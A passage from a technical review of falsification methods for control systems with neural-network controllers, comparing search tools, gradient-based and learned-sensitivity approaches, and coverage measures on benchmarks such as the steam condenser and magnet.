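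AT1 doesn't require any such memory, since anyone who has driven a car could work out what to do. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues looked at the written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, which wrote before any simulation that it needed "high throttle and low brake". On AT6a, the model correctly worked out that it had to reach a high speed early while keeping the engine speed low. But written reasoning is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, and OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning of the models behind the main results.

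The failures are also some evidence that the model was not relying on recall. Other tools had falsified AT51, AT54 and NN for years, so a model that had memorised the published counterexamples should have done better on these three. But it would have had to convert the counterexamples to a different signal format, which may be difficult.

A common test for memorisation is to rename everything in a problem and see whether the model does worse. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) examined this test in *ALIAS*, using 111 tasks in TLA+, a language for describing how software should behave. Renaming reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 18% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 9% to 7% for GPT-5. Most of the drop came from grading that required exact names. When they graded behaviour instead, the drop was about 3 percentage points for Claude and zero for GPT-5. They conclude that a lower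 score after renaming combines the effects of memorisation, grading and unfamiliar names.

In falsification, the simulator determines the score, so names can't affect it directly. But removing the word "throttle" takes away both a clue to the benchmark and the meaning that a model would use to reason. The improvement on AT1 from 25.2 simulations to 1.4 could therefore come from recognizing the benchmark, from reasoning about what the names mean, or from both. Even the numbers-only version may not have been anonymous, because the inputs kept their ranges, and a brake that goes from 0 to 325 is unusual enough to identify the transmission model.

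A better test would keep the meaningful names but change the system, for example by giving the car different gears and a different speed limit. A language model that reasons about cars should still do well, while a memorised answer might no longer work. The competition's five synthetic systems would test how a language model does without meaningful names. Khandait and colleagues describe them as automatically generated models with inputs from 0 to 1 and outputs with names like b1 and b2, so a language model could not use everyday physics and would have to rely on the formula and the scores.

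## What a neural-network controller does to the search

A neural-network controller doesn't add dimensions to the search, so researchers usually attribute the difficulty to something else. In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, for instance, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) name non-linear dynamics as one reason the usual design and verification tools work less well on such systems. But "highly non-linear" can mean several things, and some of them make violations easier to find.

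### What non-linearity costs a tester

In a linear system, the effects of the inputs simply add up. If the steam condenser with its 20 input segments were linear, the pressure at time t would be

pressure(t) = c(t) + h₁(t) × u₁ + … + h₂₀(t) × u₂₀,

where u₁ to u₂₀ are the input values. There are 21 unknown numbers for each moment, and the same 21 simulations would determine them for every moment. To find the highest possible pressure, the tester would set each input to the top of its range if its weight is positive and to the bottom if it is negative. The lowest pressure takes the opposite settings. So 21 simulations and some arithmetic would show whether the pressure can leave its limits, whereas even a coarse grid takes billions of simulations and still proves nothing. Twenty dimensions are an obstacle only because the system isn't linear.

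Many networks are linear in pieces. Their basic unit is the ReLU, which computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Take a controller with one measurement e and two such units:

command = 2 × max(0, e) − 5 × max(0, e − 1).

The command has slope 0 when e is below 0, slope 2 between 0 and 1, and slope −3 above 1. Increasing e above 1 therefore lowers the command, whereas tests only at values below 1 would suggest that it raises it. The slope jumps at 1, but the command is continuous. A gear change in the transmission model is more abrupt, because the gear itself jumps.

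The number of pieces grows quickly with the size of the network. A single layer of 64 units can divide the range of one measurement into 65 pieces, and the space of three measurements into 43,745. Feedback multiplies the possibilities, because the controller may be in a different piece at every step. Even with two pieces and 20 steps, there are about a million possible sequences (2^20). If the plant is linear, each sequence that occurs gives its own linear formula for the run, and the tester would have to repeat the arithmetic above for each one. A real run usually visits only a few pieces.

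Some networks use smooth units such as tanh, an S-shaped curve, instead of ReLUs. They have no separate pieces, and their slope changes gradually.

### Small differences in a feedback loop

The steepness of a network can matter more than its number of pieces, because errors in a feedback loop can compound. Suppose the plant's state x changes at the rate f(x, u), and the controller computes the command u from x. Let a and b be the largest slopes of f with respect to x and u, and let c be the largest slope of the controller. If two runs receive the same external input and are a distance D apart, that distance grows at a rate of at most K × D, where

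K = a + b × c.

After a time T, the runs are therefore at most e^(KT) times as far apart as they were at the start.

For T = 10, this factor is about 148 when K = 0.5, 22,000 when K = 1 and 3.3 million when K = 1.5. If a is zero and b is 0.5, the first two values of K correspond to controllers with largest slopes of 1 and 2, so doubling the controller's steepness squares the factor. A difference of 0.001 in the starting state could grow to 0.15 with the first controller and to 22 with the second. The factor also raises the constant L in the covering count, so a proof by simulation would take far more runs.

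But e^(KT) is only an upper bound. It takes the size of each slope and ignores its sign, although the purpose of most controllers is to push against deviations. Consider a plant that drifts away from its target when left alone:

rate of change of x = 0.5x + u.

With the controller u = −1.5x, the rate becomes −x, and after 10 seconds two runs are 22,000 times closer together than at the start. The formula gives K = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so the upper bound on their distance is 485 million times the starting distance. A steeper controller would increase the bound, although the runs would converge faster.

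A steep controller causes trouble when it overcorrects. Suppose the controller acts once per second, as InnoCube's does, and each command u is added to the state x. With u = −0.5x, a deviation from zero halves every second. With u = −2.5x, the state overshoots zero and becomes −1.5 times its previous value, so a deviation grows 58-fold in ten seconds.

A loop that amplifies differences makes the score a poorer guide for the search, but it may help random sampling, because amplified deviations are more likely to cross a limit. In a loop that damps differences, early inputs soon stop affecting the output and the score is smoother. However, a network that controls the plant well can make violations harder to find, because the output stays closer to its target and violations are likely to be rarer or absent.

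### Nine systems with two kinds of controller

The best-known attempt to compare traditional and neural-network controllers dates from 2022. Song and colleagues took nine Simulink models, including a chemical reactor, a rocket landing and several driver-assistance systems, and replaced their traditional controllers with networks trained by reinforcement learning, using methods such as DDPG and PPO. Some of the traditional controllers used a PID law, which reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Others used model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the system being controlled.

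They then searched for violations of each system's main safety requirement with four algorithms, running each 30 times with up to 300 simulations per run. The table covers six of the systems and one algorithm, Global Nelder–Mead, which moves a small group of tests downhill. It gives the number of successful runs out of 30, with the mean number of simulations in brackets.

| System | Traditional controller | Learned controllers |
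|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | 28 (56.7) | DDPG, PPO and TD3: 0 |
| Steam condenser | 30 (1.0) | DDPG, PPO and A2C: 0 |
| Lane keeping | 30 (75.4) | DDPG: 0; PPO: 30 (10.9); A2C: 30 (5.0); SAC: 30 (54.0) |
| Engine fuel control | 0 | DDPG: 0; PPO: 30 (6.8); A2C: 30 (6.1) |
| Adaptive cruise control | 3 (187.7) | DDPG: 1 (144.0); TD3: 25 (107.9); SAC: 1 (159.0) |
| Automatic parking | 0 | DDPG and TD3: 30 (1.0) |

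The learned controllers were harder to falsify on the reactor and the condenser, and easier on the parking system. On lane keeping, the search found violations of the PPO controller about seven times as fast as violations of the traditional one, but never found any for the DDPG controller. All the lane-keeping controllers steer the same car and must meet the same requirement, so how a network was trained can matter more than whether the controller is a network.

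The parking networks and the condenser's PID controller failed on the first simulation of every run, so we can learn little about searching from their results. Song and colleagues say they included only systems that had not violated the requirement in 100 random simulations, but these controllers can hardly have met that condition. The researchers also kept the best networks from many training attempts for each system, which probably made the learned controllers harder to falsify.

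### Why a zero is ambiguous

When a search never finds a violation, the controller may be safe or the search may have failed. Engine fuel control shows how misleading a zero can be. These are the successful runs out of 30 for all four algorithms:

| Search | Traditional controller | PPO controller |
|---|---|---|
| Global Nelder–Mead (in Breach) | 0 | 30 (6.8) |
| CMA-ES (in Breach) | 0 | 10 (28.9) |
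| Simulated annealing (in S-TaLiRo) | 9 (148.4) | 0 |
| SOAR (in S-TaLiRo) | 11 (157.4) | 0 |

Both controllers can violate the requirement, but someone using only S-TaLiRo would have concluded that the network was safer, and someone using only Breach would have concluded the opposite. S-TaLiRo's two algorithms ran up to 18,000 simulations of the PPO controller without finding a violation, while Breach's Nelder–Mead algorithm needed about seven simulations per run to find one. Breach may have succeeded because it tries extreme inputs first, as it did in the 2019 competition, but Song and colleagues don't investigate why.

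The zeros for the reactor are less likely to be failures of this kind, since all four algorithms failed on all three networks but succeeded in nearly every run on the traditional controller. The algorithms could still share a weakness. For the condenser, the random simulations give separate evidence that the networks control the pressure better. The PID controller oscillated and overshot the limit, while the learned controllers' signals were stable.

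Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for AI controllers. Each method they tested missed some violations, but the results don't establish that neural networks were the cause. The methods also missed violations of traditional controllers, and nobody knows how many of the networks that were never falsified can fail. A cleaner experiment would train a network to copy a traditional controller with known violations, check that the network has them too, and run the same searches on both.

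### Later comparisons

Yusuf and Gaaloul compared the two kinds of controller again in 2025, on eight of the same systems. They ran S-TaLiRo's simulated annealing on three of them, covering eight requirements in total, with the same limits of 30 runs and 300 simulations. On average, it found violations in 26.25 of 30 runs with the traditional controllers and 18.25 with the learned (DDPG) controllers. They write that it found violations of seven requirements with the traditional controllers and five with the learned ones, but their table shows eight and six.

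They tested the condenser with four learned controllers:

| Condenser controller | Runs with a violation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 30 of 30 | 0.2 seconds |
| A2C | 29 of 30 | 70.2 seconds |
| DDPG | 26 of 30 | 59.4 seconds |
| TD3 | 25 of 30 | 80.4 seconds |
| PPO | 24 of 30 | 85.6 seconds |

Yusuf and Gaaloul attribute the longer times to the complexity that AI adds. A simpler explanation is that the PID controller breaks the requirement on almost any input, as it did in the 2022 experiment, so the search can stop at once.

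In 2022, simulated annealing had never found a violation by a learned condenser controller, but the requirement was looser. The pressure could deviate from its target by 0.5 in either direction, whereas in 2025 it had to stay between 87 and 87.5, a band half as wide. The networks may also have differed, since TD3 was not among the condenser controllers in the 2022 results. Still, simulated annealing can evidently falsify networks on this plant when the limits are tight, which makes it more likely that it found no violations in 2022 because the controllers kept the pressure within the looser limits.

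Yusuf and Gaaloul also measured complexity by counting the blocks in each Simulink model. The learned version had more blocks in six of the eight systems, but the count fell from 604 to 210 for lane keeping and from 350 to 291 for the chemical reactor. In the 2022 experiment, the reactor's learned controllers were harder to falsify than its traditional one, while three of the four learned lane-keeping controllers were generally easier. Block counts therefore don't predict how hard the search is. They also measure a network's complexity poorly, because a single block can contain a network of any size.

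In the competition's five synthetic systems, a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, represents the whole system. The prescribed format gives each input only four values. In 2026, ForeSee found violations in four to six of ten runs on three of these systems and in no runs on the other two. No tool that tried SB2, one of those two, in 2025 or 2026 found a violation. Systems built in the same way can therefore differ widely in difficulty, although SB2 may have no violations.

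### A magnet with two tolerances

In the competition's magnet benchmark, called NN, the target height can vary between 1 and 3. The controller comes from a MathWorks demonstration. A network learns to predict the magnet's next position in the form

f + g × command,

where f and g depend on recent positions and commands. The controller then solves this equation for the command that should bring the magnet to the target. Dividing by g can make the command very sensitive where g is small.

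The magnet may stray from its target by a tolerance of

0.005 + β × target.

Whenever the error exceeds this tolerance between seconds 1 and 37, the magnet must return to within the tolerance in at most two seconds and then stay there for at least one second. The standard version has β = 0.03, which allows an error of up to 0.035 at a height of 1 and 0.095 at a height of 3. A second version, NNβ, has β = 0.04, which raises these limits to 0.045 and 0.125.

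Suppose the target moves to 2 and the magnet wobbles around it for several seconds, with an error that reaches 0.07 every half second. With β = 0.03 the tolerance is 0.065, so the magnet never spends a full second inside it and the run violates the requirement. With β = 0.04 the tolerance is 0.085, and the same run passes. Every input that violates the requirement with β = 0.04 also violates it with β = 0.03, so the larger value makes the requirement easier to meet.

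The next table shows how the tools performed with freely chosen inputs and with the prescribed format of three constant segments. FReaK's results are from 2025 and the rest are from the 2026 competition, as reported by Khandait and colleagues.

| Search | Free inputs, β = 0.03 | Free inputs, β = 0.04 | Three segments, β = 0.03 | Three segments, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 of 10 (38.6) | not run | 10 of 10 (277.2) | not run |
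| ARIsTEO | 3 of 10 (25.0) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (129.2) | 4 of 10 (357.8) |
| ATheNA | 10 of 10 (198.3) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (52.9) | 1 of 10 (305.0) |
| ConBO-LS | 10 of 10 (366.9) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (75.9) | 0 of 10 |
| ForeSee | 10 of 10 (72.9) | 9 of 10 (326.1) | 10 of 10 (126.6) | 5 of 10 (808.8) |
| FReaK | 10 of 10 (2.0) | 10 of 10 (30.9) | 10 of 10 (37.2) | 10 of 10 (534.0) |

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list random sampling as unsuccessful on NNβ with free inputs, and on NNx, the F-16 and the condenser. But Khandait (*ARCH-COMP 2025*, 2025) explains that the competition never ran random sampling on the free-input versions of these four problems.

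The standard requirement is not hard to violate, since about 2.6% of random tests with free inputs violated it. Random sampling never violated AT1, a requirement on the transmission model, even though that model contains no neural network.

When β was raised by 0.01, ATheNA and ConBO-LS no longer found any violations with free inputs, while ForeSee still succeeded in nine of ten runs. FReaK needed about 15 times as many simulations as at the lower value in both formats. The magnet, the network and the allowed inputs are the same for both values of β, so a more non-linear controller can't explain the change. Violations are rarer at the higher value, and the tools differ in how well they find rare violations.

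High dimension can't explain the failures either. An input with three constant segments has only three dimensions, yet with β = 0.04 ForeSee missed the violation in half of its 1,500-simulation runs. With β = 0.03, random sampling took seven times as long with these inputs as with free inputs. Free inputs can change the target more often, and the magnet can overshoot at each change.

On the standard version, FReaK needed an average of 2.0 simulations to find a violation. It uses one random simulation to build its first surrogate, so the first test generated from that surrogate typically produced a violation. Despite the network's non-linearity, one run was typically enough to build a model, linear in transformed coordinates, that could be used to find a violation.

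### A condenser with a narrow input

The steam condenser looks like a better example of a network making the search fail. A power plant's condenser cools steam back into water, and the controller adjusts the flow of cooling water to hold the pressure steady. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) introduced the benchmark in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*. The condenser has five state variables. They trained the controller, a recurrent network with six memory values and smooth tanh units, to imitate a well-known type of controller. The network's memory normally starts at zero, so it adds no dimensions to the search.

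The tester controls only the steam flow, which may vary between 3.99 and 4.01, or 0.25% either side of 4. The input has 20 prescribed segments of 1.75 seconds each, but the pressure limits apply only during the last five seconds, which overlap only the last three segments. Earlier segments can affect the pressure in that period only through the state of the plant and the memory of the network. If the control loop quickly damps the effects of those segments, the effective dimension of the search is much lower than 20. ATheNA's hand-written score also focuses on the late segments, rewarding large swings in the steam flow from second 29.5 onwards.

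In 2026, six tools failed on the condenser with free inputs: ARIsTEO, ATheNA, FalCAuN, ForeSee, ConBO-LS and Part-X. The same tools, except FalCAuN, also failed with the prescribed segments. FReaK succeeded ten times in 2025, all with free inputs, after a mean of 45 simulations and a median of 29. The 2025 results contain no FReaK entry for the prescribed segments, so its successes don't show that those inputs can violate the requirement.

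FReaK's success suggests that the network's non-linearity is not the main obstacle. The method, described in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024), uses a surrogate model with linear dynamics to suggest tests. If the condenser's behaviour were too irregular for such a model to capture, those tests should have been little better than guesses.

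The narrow input range is a likely explanation. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough distance. If the slope of the pressure's response changes steadily by 10% between the middle and the edge of the input range, a straight line drawn with the slope at the middle gives an effect at the edge that is off by only 5%. The network may be strongly non-linear over its whole range of possible measurements, but these tests probably use only a small part of that range.

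Some direct evidence also suggests that such models can be accurate, though on simpler systems. *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization* (2021) tested them on several small non-linear systems, including a steam governor with three variables. With about 70 transformed coordinates, the relative error stayed below a few per cent. However, the governor's starting values varied by only 0.05 in each direction, and the paper leaves bounds on the error to future research. FReaK uses fewer coordinates, but it can tolerate a larger error because it checks every suggested test on the real simulator.

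Non-linearity may still have contributed to the other tools' failures. ARIsTEO, which uses a linear surrogate, never found a violation in the condenser. It may have failed because it lacks FReaK's transformed coordinates or because it lacks FReaK's exact solver. Running FReaK's solver on ARIsTEO's surrogate would help separate these explanations. Signal shapes may matter too, since Breach and S-TaLiRo falsified the condenser in 2021 with freely chosen shapes and no linear surrogate.

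The requirement may cause more difficulty for FReaK than the network does. *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) identifies the optimisation step as the bottleneck, because the computation it needs can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables that encode the requirement. The pressure only has to cross one of two limits at a single moment to violate the condenser's requirement, while the magnet's requirement has nested time windows and many more combinations to consider.

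The tools have not found a violation in the prescribed format of 20 equal segments. If the condenser is close to linear over this narrow range, treating it as linear would give a good idea of whether this format allows a violation at all. Estimating the weights would take 21 simulations, and checking the predicted highest and lowest pressures would take a few more. If the predicted pressures were well inside the limits, that would suggest no violation exists, but proving it would require a bound on the approximation's error.

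## Searching with access to the neural network itself

The searches described so far can treat a neural-network controller as a black box that turns measurements into commands. The engineer who trained the network usually also has its weights and can read every unit's output at each time step. With these, the engineer can compute, without running the plant, how a command responds to a small change in a measurement, which units a test activates, and what the network would do in any state. This information has helped some searches a great deal, but published comparisons rarely show that those searches needed it.

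### One backward pass for all the inputs

Suppose a tester has simulated one run of the steam condenser and wants to know how to change its 20 input values to lower the robustness. Changing each value slightly in turn takes 20 more simulations. If the tester can differentiate both the plant and the network, a single backward pass through the run gives the derivative of the robustness with respect to all 20 values.

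Take again the plant that adds the controller's command u to its state x once per second. With an external input w, the rule is

next x = x + u + w, where u = −0.5x.

A small change in x carries over to the next step multiplied by

g = (slope of the plant in x) + (slope of the plant in u) × (slope of the controller),

which is 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5. With a neural network, the controller's slope varies from step to step, and with several state variables g becomes a matrix. The procedure stays the same:

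1. Simulate the run and find the critical time, the moment that determines the robustness.
2. Compute the slope of the robustness with respect to the state at that moment, and call it λ.
3. Go back one step. Multiply λ by the plant's slope in w to get the slope for that step's input, then multiply λ by g.
4. Repeat step 3 back to the start of the run, where λ is the slope for the initial condition.
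5. Change the initial condition and all the inputs slightly in the direction that lowers the robustness, keep them within their limits, and simulate again.

If x must be below 10 after 20 steps, the robustness is 10 − x. Its slope is −1 with respect to the last input, −0.5 for the one before it, and about −0.000002 for the first. Raising any input brings the run closer to a violation, and the tester can see from the slopes which inputs matter most.

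The backward pass processes each time step once, so it takes about as much computation when the signal is described by 5,000 numbers as by 20. In any number of dimensions, a small enough step down the slopes also lowers a smooth score unless every slope is zero, whereas a random change may not lower it.

### How slopes mislead

With the steeper controller u = −2.5x, g is −1.5 and the first input's slope is about 2,200 in size, so raising that input by 0.01 moves the final state by about 22. Engineers call such a large slope an exploding gradient. In a non-linear loop, it usually holds only over a tiny range, so the search has to take very small steps or risk landing somewhere unrelated.

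Gradients can also vanish. In the loop with g = 0.5 this is harmless, because the early inputs have almost no effect. In a network, however, the gradient can be close to zero even where a large change would have a large effect. A tanh unit whose weighted sum is 5 has a slope of only 0.00018, so small changes to the sum barely change the output, but moving the sum to −5 would switch the output from about +1 to −1.

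Exact slopes do not fix a bad score either. *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail verdict has a slope of zero almost everywhere, and replaces it with a smooth likelihood that the run meets the requirement. It calculates with logarithms because the likelihood can be too small for a computer to represent. The robustness of AT54, the requirement on staying in fourth gear, has plateaus where the slope is also zero. A gradient search also stops when it reaches a local minimum, as hill climbing does.

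### Gradients on the steam condenser

Yaghoubi and Fainekos tried the method on the condenser when they introduced that benchmark. Robustness is awkward to differentiate because it switches between margins, so they held two things fixed in each round: the critical time, and the nearest point at which the state would break the requirement. They then minimised half the squared distance between the state and that point. Their backward pass runs in continuous time:

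rate of change of λ = −A(t)ᵀ λ

change in the input at time t = −B(t)ᵀ λ(t).

A and B are the slopes of the whole loop with respect to its state and its input. Simulink can compute both at chosen moments along a run, so the method doesn't explicitly need the network's weights or the plant's equations. Yaghoubi and Fainekos call it grey-box for this reason. It requires smooth units such as tanh, though they expect that it could be extended to ReLUs. Computation grows linearly with the number of memoryless layers, but the matrices grow with the square of the number of state and memory values.

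On its own, the gradient search found no violation. Starting from constant steam flows of 3.99, 4.00 and 4.01, it cut the robustness from 0.24, 0.21 and 0.17 to between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and stopped there. This may be partly because the quantity it minimises is lowest exactly at the limit. The slope of that quantity shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, so the steps get smaller as the run nears the limit. On a second, simpler system, the method found a violation of only 0.0000008.

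Yaghoubi and Fainekos therefore combined it with two global searches. Random sampling handed over to the gradient search after 50 tests in a row without improvement, and simulated annealing did so after 30. Each combination had 50 runs of up to 60 seconds:

| Search | Runs with a violation | Average lowest robustness | Average simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 0.0843 | 600 |
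| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 0.0503 | 600 |
| Random sampling with gradients | 50 of 50 | −0.0018 | 87.5 |
| Simulated annealing with gradients | 50 of 50 | −0.0016 | 62.3 |

The gradients took little time to compute. The combined searches took roughly 0.2 seconds per simulation, compared with 0.1 seconds for the plain searches, but they needed far fewer simulations.

The experiment shows that the combination works on this problem, but not that slopes were the only reason. The gradient search could change the steam flow at every instant, whereas falsification tools normally vary a short list of control points. The shape of the signal matters a lot on the condenser. The experiment also compared the search with a narrow range of other methods. *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review, criticizes the case studies for omitting other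 recent black-box methods and all white-box ones. Later tools, including FReaK, found violations of the condenser's requirement without differentiating the network.

More recent work computes gradients from a learned model of the whole system. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) train a network to predict how fast the state changes, convert it into explicit formulas, and run a gradient-based search on those formulas. They report needing orders of magnitude fewer runs of the real system than methods that don't model its dynamics. If gradients from a learned model are accurate enough, a tester can get most of the benefit of gradient-based search without access to the controller's internals.

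### Learning how to move the starting point

A tester can also learn the loop's response from recorded runs. Write ξ(x₀, t) for the state at time t of a run that starts at x₀. The sensitivity to a change v in the starting state is

Φ(x₀, v, t) = ξ(x₀ + v, t) − ξ(x₀, t).

For falsification, it is more useful to ask the reverse question of how the initial state should change so that the state at time t moves by v. Goyal and Duggirala call the answer the inverse sensitivity. If a loop halves every deviation by time t, moving the state at time t by 1 requires moving the initial state by 2. The inverse sensitivity of a linear system doesn't depend on where the run is, but for most other systems it does, and no formula gives it.

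NeuralExplorer, a tool from 2020, trains a neural network to learn how the distance between two runs at a given time relates to the distance between their starting states. Any two recorded runs provide an example at every time step, because the tester knows both distances. Fifty runs make 1,225 pairs. The training uses only recorded states, so the method works even if the tester can't see inside the controller.

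Its successor is NExG, which Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022), in *NExG*, designed to be more accurate close to the target. To find a run that enters an unsafe region, it works as follows:

1. Simulate a run from a random start. Pick a point z in the unsafe region, and the time t at which the run comes closest to z.
2. Measure the gap between the run's state at time t and z.
3. Ask the trained network how to change the start so that the state at time t moves by a fraction s of the gap. Make the change, and move the start back to the edge of the allowed set if it has left it.
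4. Repeat step 3 p times in all, assuming each time that the state moved as intended.
5. Simulate from the new start to see where the run really goes. Stop if it enters the unsafe region. Otherwise return to step 2.

With perfect predictions, each round would leave a fraction 1 − sp of the gap, so with sp = 0.5 the gap would halve every time. Goyal and colleagues prove a similar result for imperfect predictions. Suppose that by time t the loop stretches the distance between two runs by a factor of at least η₁ and at most η₂, and that the predictions have a relative error of at most ε, plus a small absolute error. After k rounds the gap is then at most

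(1 − spγ)^k × (initial gap) + a remainder, where γ = 1 − ε × η₂/η₁.

The remainder comes from the absolute error. With ε = 10% and η₂/η₁ = 3, γ is 0.7 and each round leaves 65% of the gap instead of 50%. At η₂/η₁ = 10, γ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. A loop that strongly amplifies some differences and damps others therefore needs very accurate predictions, and Goyal and colleagues warn that the method can fail badly on chaotic systems.

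The theorem also assumes that the starting point can move anywhere, so it doesn't cover searches that run into the edge of the allowed set. The tested version learns only the direction of the change and sets its length by a simple rule, so the theorem applies to it only if those lengths are close enough to the right ones.

On 20 systems with neural-network controllers, NExG's final distance from the target was between 0.3% and 3.9% of the original distance, after 4 to 17 simulations on average. NeuralExplorer's was between 4% and 23%, and it usually took more than 20 simulations. NeuralExplorer had learned mainly from pairs of runs that were far apart, so its errors stayed large even when only a small correction remained.

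Goyal and colleagues then compared NExG with S-TaLiRo on requirements of the form "never enter this small box during this time window". The table shows results for some of the 20 systems, averaged over 250 runs. S-TaLiRo could use up to 100 simulations (150 on the cruise-control systems), and NExG could use up to 50.

| System | State variables | S-TaLiRo: simulations (final robustness) | NExG: simulations (final robustness) |
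|---|---|---|---|
| Arch-1 | 2 | 12 (−0.01) | 3 (−0.01) |
| Arch-7 | 3 | 36 (0.008) | 9 (0.001) |
| Arch-8 | 4 | 76 (0.005) | 22 (0.005) |
| Arch-9-III | 4 | 98 (0.058) | 6 (−0.009) |
| Cruise control, 3-layer network | 6 | 150 (0.10) | 15 (−0.001) |
| Cruise control, 10-layer network | 6 | 145 (0.14) | 34 (0.015) |

NExG used fewer simulations than S-TaLiRo on all 20 systems. Its average robustness stayed above zero on three of them, compared with eleven for S-TaLiRo, but the averages don't show how many runs succeeded. The simulation counts exclude the 440 training runs per system. On the cruise control with a three-layer network, NExG saved 135 simulations per search, so it would make up for the training runs by the fourth search. On Arch-1 it saved nine per search, so making up for them would take about 49 searches. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may seem unfair,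 but reply that the trained network describes the system in general and so can be reused for any number of unsafe regions.

The two approaches can also work together. In one case, S-TaLiRo had failed to find a counterexample after 100 simulations. Goyal and colleagues then started NExG from S-TaLiRo's best run, and NExG's fourth run was a counterexample. But NExG varies only the initial state and can't yet handle an external input signal, so it can't be used on the transmission, the magnet or the condenser.

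### Activating the network in new ways

Programmers often measure how thorough their tests are by counting the lines of code the tests run. A neural network runs all its arithmetic in every test, so testers count units instead. A unit is covered if its output passes a threshold in at least one test. For example, if a set of tests covers 144 of the 192 units in InnoCube's three layers, the coverage is 75%.

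A controller runs repeatedly, and its behaviour may depend on how its activations change over time. The robustness score reflects only the system's outputs, so it can't show whether a search has explored these changes. *FalsifAI* (2023) addresses this with eight measures of coverage over time. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) explains two of them. Instant coverage is the share of units that activate at least once within a time window, and timed coverage is the share that stay active for a given duration. Other measures count the units that rank among the most active, or whose output rises or falls by more than a set amount within an interval.

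Suppose a unit's outputs at five successive steps are 0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. The unit counts towards instant coverage, but not towards timed coverage if the required duration is three steps. It counts as rising if the set amount is 0.4 in one step, because it jumps from 0.1 to 0.6.

*Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, 2023) describes the tool, also called FalsifAI, as having two loops. The outer loop handles exploration by generating input signals and favouring those that raise activation coverage. The inner loop handles exploitation by starting from such a signal and searching nearby for inputs that minimise robustness, the ordinary score.

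The tool's developers tested it on adaptive cruise control, engine fuel control and a DC-to-DC power converter. More than 12,000 runs covered six requirements and 18 networks. The developers compared the tool with Breach, S-TaLiRo and a version of their own tool whose outer loop ignores the network and spreads its tests evenly over the input space. *FalsifAI*, a poster on the work by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, reports that the tool clearly beat Breach and S-TaLiRo on one cruise-control requirement with six different networks. It was not always better than the version that ignored the network.

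That last comparison is the most relevant to whether looking inside the network helps. Breach and S-TaLiRo lack the outer loop, so beating them could simply mean that starting the descent from many different places helps. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues do conclude from a wider comparison that all eight measures guided the search better than coverage of the input space. Activation coverage therefore seems to add something, but probably much less than the comparison with Breach and S-TaLiRo suggests.

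A new pattern of activations need not mean a new danger, and a new danger need not come with a new pattern. Take the small controller with two ReLU units,

command = 2 × max(0, e) − 5 × max(0, e − 1).

A single test with measurement e = 1.1 activates both units, so instant coverage reaches 100%, and the command is 1.7. At e = 3 the same two units are active, but the command is −4, which pushes the plant the other way. Testing this second case adds no instant coverage, so the measure does not guide the search towards it. Measures that track how much an output changes would be more likely to detect the difference, which supports FalsifAI's additions.

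Studies of neural networks in general support the objection. In image classifiers, a few ordinary training pictures can activate every unit. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), on networks that control electrical stimulation of the nervous system, cites four earlier studies for the view that activations are often a poor guide to a network's outputs. It instead proposes six measures based on the outputs, which favour stimulation patterns that are unlike earlier ones or close to a safety limit. Ernst and Fejlek's output space exploration follows a similar idea and did well without access to a controller. Nobody seems to have compared it with FalsifAI on the same networks, which would be the natural way to settle the question.

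Activations may be more useful after a violation is found than before. In *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) use how activations change over time to locate the fault in the controller, a task for which a robustness score is little help.

### A simple program in place of the network

If the tester can run the network on any measurement, a program can learn to imitate it. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, built a tool called Synthify on this idea. It replaces the network with one or a few linear control laws, much like the two-constant law on InnoCube, and leaves the plant as it is. The search then takes four steps:

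1. Fit the numbers in the simple program so that it behaves like the network.
2. Choose one part of the requirement. Usually this is the part that looks most promising so far, but with a small probability it is a random one.
3. Use simulated annealing to look for a violation of that part, with the program in control.
4. Run any violating input again with the real network in control.

The last step removes false alarms, as it does for a surrogate of the whole system.

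The second step addresses requirements with several parts. One self-driving example requires a heading within 90 degrees and a distance of less than 2 metres from the centre of the road. An ordinary search tends to keep finding violations of the easier part and never finds violations of the other.

Shi and colleagues tested Synthify against Ψ-TaLiRo on eight systems with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. With the same number of attempts, Synthify's success rate was 83.5% higher on average in relative terms, which would be equivalent to a rise from 50 successes in 100 attempts to about 92. Synthify also found a single violation 12.8 times as fast, and its violations covered 137.7% more of the requirements' parts.

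The program's speed explains why Synthify completed the same number of attempts 5.6 times as fast, but it doesn't obviously explain why more of them succeeded. Choosing one part of the requirement at a time may account for much of the higher success rate, and this technique would work with the original network too.

The program saves more time when the network accounts for more of the simulation's running time. Shi and colleagues cite networks that take 4 to 50 times as long to run as linear controllers. If the network takes 9 milliseconds of a 10-millisecond step, removing it makes the simulation ten times as fast. If the plant takes 9 milliseconds and the network takes 1, removing the network makes the simulation only about 11% faster. In an industrial model that takes hours per run, the plant is probably the slow part. InnoCube's network needs only about 11,000 multiplications per simulated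 second, which a modern processor finishes in well under a millisecond.

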